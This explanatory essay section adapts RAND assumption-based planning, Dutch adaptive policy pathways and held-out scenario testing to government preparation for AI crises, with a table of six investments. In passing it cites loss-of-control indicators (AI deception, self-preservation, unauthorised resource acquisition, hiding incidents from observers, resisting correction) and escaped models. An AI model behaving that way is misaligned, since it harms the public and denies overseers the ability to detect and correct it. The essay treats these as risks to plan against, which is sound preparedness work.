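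People often misjudge which assumptions are load-bearing. The Army assumed it would fight alongside other countries' forces and spent heavily preparing to do so. But it would operate in much the same way if it had to fight alone, so Dewar and colleagues did not count this assumption as load-bearing. The assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because its doctrine would have had serious problems if they had not.

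That doctrine was a draft covering up to the next 15 years. The RAND researchers found 23 assumptions behind it, eight of them unstated. To find out what might make those assumptions fail, they asked 16 colleagues, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Each asked ten yes-or-no questions about the world, then guessed what the Army now did. Their questions, such as whether the United Nations could now enforce sanctions militarily, showed which changes they thought possible.

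The researchers matched these changes to the assumptions and took four of the pairs to a three-day workshop. For a future in which American long-range weapons no longer worked, participants suggested spending more on research into defeating countermeasures as a shaping action. They found it much harder to shape a future in which the United Nations took over peacekeeping, because the Army controlled so little of it. For that future they designed a different army, with a small combat force and more work at home.

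There is little evidence that the method improves outcomes. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and that even watching one plan for years would not be enough without a competing plan to compare it with. They count the method as a success because Army planners found it useful, but planners could like a method that did not help them.

### Whether to act now or wait

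Dewar and colleagues also give a rule for deciding which actions can wait. Planners can wait for a signpost if it will appear early enough to leave time for the action. If they expect no warning, they can wait only if the action would be quick enough to help after the assumption has failed. A government that needs two years to recruit and train analysts but expects only six months' warning has to start recruiting now. Waiting will seldom be safe in AI crises if Mengesha and colleagues are right that all but one of the capabilities they rated generally need preparing in advance.

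The rule depends on good signposts, which Dewar and colleagues say must be unambiguous and hard to fake. As signposts for AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* gives seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1 the behaviour has appeared only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems in use, level 3 means a consistent pattern of them, and at level 5 attempts to correct the systems no longer work.

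These indicators are useful for monitoring the overall danger, but they only partly meet the two conditions. Observers could disagree about when isolated incidents become a pattern. Several of the indicators also involve an AI system hiding what it does, so if observers see no incidents, the system could be safe or could be hiding them well.

A planner testing a single investment can often find a clearer signpost. If the investment is a secure line to three AI companies, the signpost could be a fourth company releasing a model as capable as theirs. That release would be public, and it would bear directly on whether a line to only three companies is enough.

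### When a measure stops working

Dutch researchers who work on water management developed a method that pays more attention to timing. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, set out ten steps, which in outline are:

1. Define success in terms that someone can measure.
2. Find out in which futures the current arrangements would fall short, and list measures that could help.
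3. For each measure, work out the conditions under which it would no longer be enough. This is its *tipping point*, and the date on which it arrives is the measure's *sell-by date*, which differs between scenarios.
4. Draw a map, much like a metro map, of which measures can follow which. Each route through the map is a pathway.
5. Choose a few preferred pathways, and set signposts and triggers for moving from one measure to the next.
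6. Take the first measures, along with any steps that keep the later ones possible, and start monitoring.

The method was tested on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. The plan had to prevent floods for a century and keep water shortages to about one year in ten. The existing arrangements were estimated to last about 30 years, and some improvements would add roughly another ten. Raising the lake by 1.1 metres in spring would be enough until after 2100, but it would be expensive and would damage wildlife habitats. It made little sense to start with this measure, because the government could take it later. However, the government might soon need rules on building near the water to keep that option open.

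Haasnoot and colleagues present the case as an illustration and base their dates largely on expert judgement. In newer modelling, the existing arrangements met the same target for about 50 years. An error of 20 years matters less than it seems because, under the plan, officials switch when they see the tipping point approaching, whatever the year.

London has used an adaptive plan of this kind for its flood defences since 2012. The Thames Barrier closes to keep out high tides, and its operators need time between closures to maintain it. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* gives a limit of about 50 closures a year on average. When new projections showed that the barrier would reach this limit sooner, officials moved the first deadline for raising London's other defences from 2065 to 2050.

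The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* adds that officials must now choose the barrier's replacement by 2040 instead of 2050. They have kept every option open because the options' costs and benefits turned out to be closer than they had thought. The 2023 update called for the replacement to be working by 2070, but RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that London would need a new barrier 20 years earlier. Because the planners had chosen something to measure, they found out decades in advance that their original dates were wrong.

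AI planners may have only months, and they have no equivalent of a tide gauge, but they can still identify what would make each measure stop working. For example, a government might first rely on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily, which works until one refuses. It could then order that company to suspend its model, which works until anyone can download an equally capable one. After that, the government would mostly have to protect the targets, such as banks and power grids. Strengthening a power grid takes years, so the work would have to begin while the suspension order still seemed to be enough.

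### Judging an investment on unseen scenarios

Both methods rely heavily on planners to find the faults in their own work. Machine-learning researchers have a routine check for a similar problem. A model can memorise the examples it learned from, so they test it on "held-out" examples that it has never seen. A planner could test an investment in the same way:

1. Two groups write scenarios separately, and neither sees the other's work or the investment.
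2. Planners design the investment on a fixed budget, using only the first group's scenarios. A rival team spends the same budget on something else.
3. Officials who would have to respond in a real crisis play through scenarios from both sets. Some have the investment, some have the rival one, and some have neither.
4. Judges who do not know which group wrote each scenario estimate how much harm each response would have prevented.
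5. The planners compare the investment's results on the two sets.

Suppose that the procedure for an escaped model helps in nine of the ten scenarios its writers used, but in only three of the ten they had not seen. The team of engineers helps in seven of the first ten and six of the second. The procedure does better on the familiar scenarios, but its drop from nine to three shows how narrow it is. Testing both investments also provides the comparison that Dewar and colleagues found missing.

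The second result gives a rough idea of how often the procedure would fit a crisis, which a planner needs to compare with the break-even probability. But ten scenarios are too few for a good estimate. Even if they were a random sample, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Twelve in forty would narrow the range to about 17% to 47%. Both rates come from scenarios that people write, and real crises may be very different.

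This test is a proposal, though several published exercises come close to it. In the Army study, a panel separate from the officers who wrote the doctrine supplied the possible changes, but the researchers chose which changes to match with which assumptions. Lempert and colleagues had experts invent surprises for a finished strategy, but tested the strategy only in a computer model. Gorman and colleagues put drone teams into unfamiliar conditions but did not test plans. Mengesha and colleagues used scenarios they had built themselves.

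An easier version would use real events. Someone could take an AI crisis plan from 2025 and judge how much of it would have helped in the three AI events of 2026. The plan's writers could not have tailored it to those events, but the judges would know how the events turned out, and three cases are a small sample.

### Six investments

The table applies these methods to six investments a government might consider. The lead times are rough guesses and would differ between countries.

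| Investment | Load-bearing assumption | Surprise that breaks it | Lead time | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure line to AI companies | The crisis starts at a company on the line | It starts at a company nobody has contacted | 6 to 18 months | Call every company without warning on a Sunday night |
| Staff who can analyse unfamiliar models | They can get hold of the model and enough computers to run it | A foreign developer refuses access | 1 to 3 years | Give them a new model with a hidden fault and one day to find it |
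| Draft order to suspend a model | A company that has to obey the order still controls the model | Someone has stolen or published the weights | Weeks, or years if it needs a new law | Pay an outside lawyer to attack it |
| Flexible reserve fund | Someone can supply what is missing, and officials can pay in time | Every government wants the same few experts that week | 3 to 12 months | Try to hire one expert within 48 hours |
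| Procedure for shutting down data centres | The dangerous system runs in data centres the government can reach | It has spread to private computers or abroad | 6 to 12 months | Have one operator walk through it and list who would lose service |
| Relationship with one minister | The minister stays in office and is in charge of the crisis | A reshuffle, or a crisis that belongs to another department | 6 to 12 months | Make a practice call while the minister is on a plane |

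Most of these checks would take a few days and could fail for simple administrative reasons. An official who tries to hire an expert within 48 hours may find that the rules require three written quotes. The companies may have given the government a phone number that nobody answers at weekends. These faults are easy to correct before a crisis, but correcting them during a four-day crisis could take half the available time.

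A failed check also suggests what to do next. If the analysts could not obtain a foreign model, a shaping action would be an agreement with the testing institute in the developer's country. A hedging action would be to practise examining a model using only its answers, which would teach the analysts less but would not require the developer's permission.

### General in one respect and narrow in another

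A secure line to three AI companies could carry a warning about many kinds of danger, such as a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escaped model, but only if the danger starts at one of those companies. If a crisis is equally likely to begin at any of six developers, the line will miss half of all crises. The missing companies may also be the ones that matter most, since the first to join are probably those already most willing to talk to the government.

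Experience can hide gaps in a government's contacts. Anthropic was at the centre of all three AI events of 2026, so a government with contacts only at that company would have seemed well connected. A planner can find such gaps by varying one feature of a crisis at a time, including who causes it, where it happens and when. Mengesha and colleagues' scenarios do some of this.

The relationship with a minister could help in any crisis, but only while the minister is in office. An organisation can make the investment much less fragile by also getting to know the minister's civil servants, who often stay when the minister leaves. A similarly easy way to improve on the secure line is to publish an emergency number that any developer can call. An unfamiliar developer would be trusted less, but would at least reach someone.

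Investments can also share a weakness. The secure line and the suspension order both depend on a company still controlling its model, so a theft of the weights could make both useless at once. If each had a 30% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 9% if the failures were independent, but 30% if they always had the same cause.

Assumption-based planning can easily miss this. Dewar and colleagues recommend considering failures one at a time, because ten vulnerable assumptions could fail in 1,023 combinations. Planners can keep most of that simplicity by sorting their investments by what each depends on and checking whether anything would still work if a shared assumption failed.

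### Surprises that nobody imagines

Most of these tests depend on someone imagining the scenarios, so they will miss a surprise that nobody thought of. Dewar accepts this, writing that a planner "cannot hope to identify all the possible ways in which a plan could fail".

Planners can prepare for an assumption to fail without knowing why it would. During the Cold War, the US Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways this assumption could have failed, such as an invasion, a request from the Europeans to leave, or opposition from American voters. It failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which planners would not have considered the most likely cause. But an army that had worked out what to do without large forces in Europe would have been better prepared, whatever the cause.

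A ministry could use the same idea without writing a scenario. The organiser of a drill could list everything the ministry relies on, pick one item at random and forbid its use for the day. If the item were the secure line, officials would have to manage without it, and nobody would need to decide whether a cyberattack, a lawsuit or a chief executive's decision had cut it off.

Outsiders can also foresee many surprises that the planners cannot imagine. Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list of assumptions and telling them that these are all the planners could think of, which invites them to add something obvious. In 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed the economy would keep booming. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished.

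Outsiders help less if they have the same ideas as the planners. Two groups that have read the same reports about AI will write similar scenarios, and an investment will then do well on the held-out set without being general. Recruiting the second group from hospitals, insurers or the electricity industry should reduce the overlap, though its members may need help keeping the AI in their scenarios realistic.

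Testing will still miss some assumptions, particularly those that every investment shares. All six investments in the table depend on officials realising that a crisis has begun. If people handed over decisions to AI systems gradually, with no single alarming event, officials might never use the line or sign the order, even though both had passed every check. Failing a test is therefore stronger evidence than passing one. A channel that misses half the developers is clearly too narrow, but one that reaches all of them could still be useless in a crisis that no developer notices.
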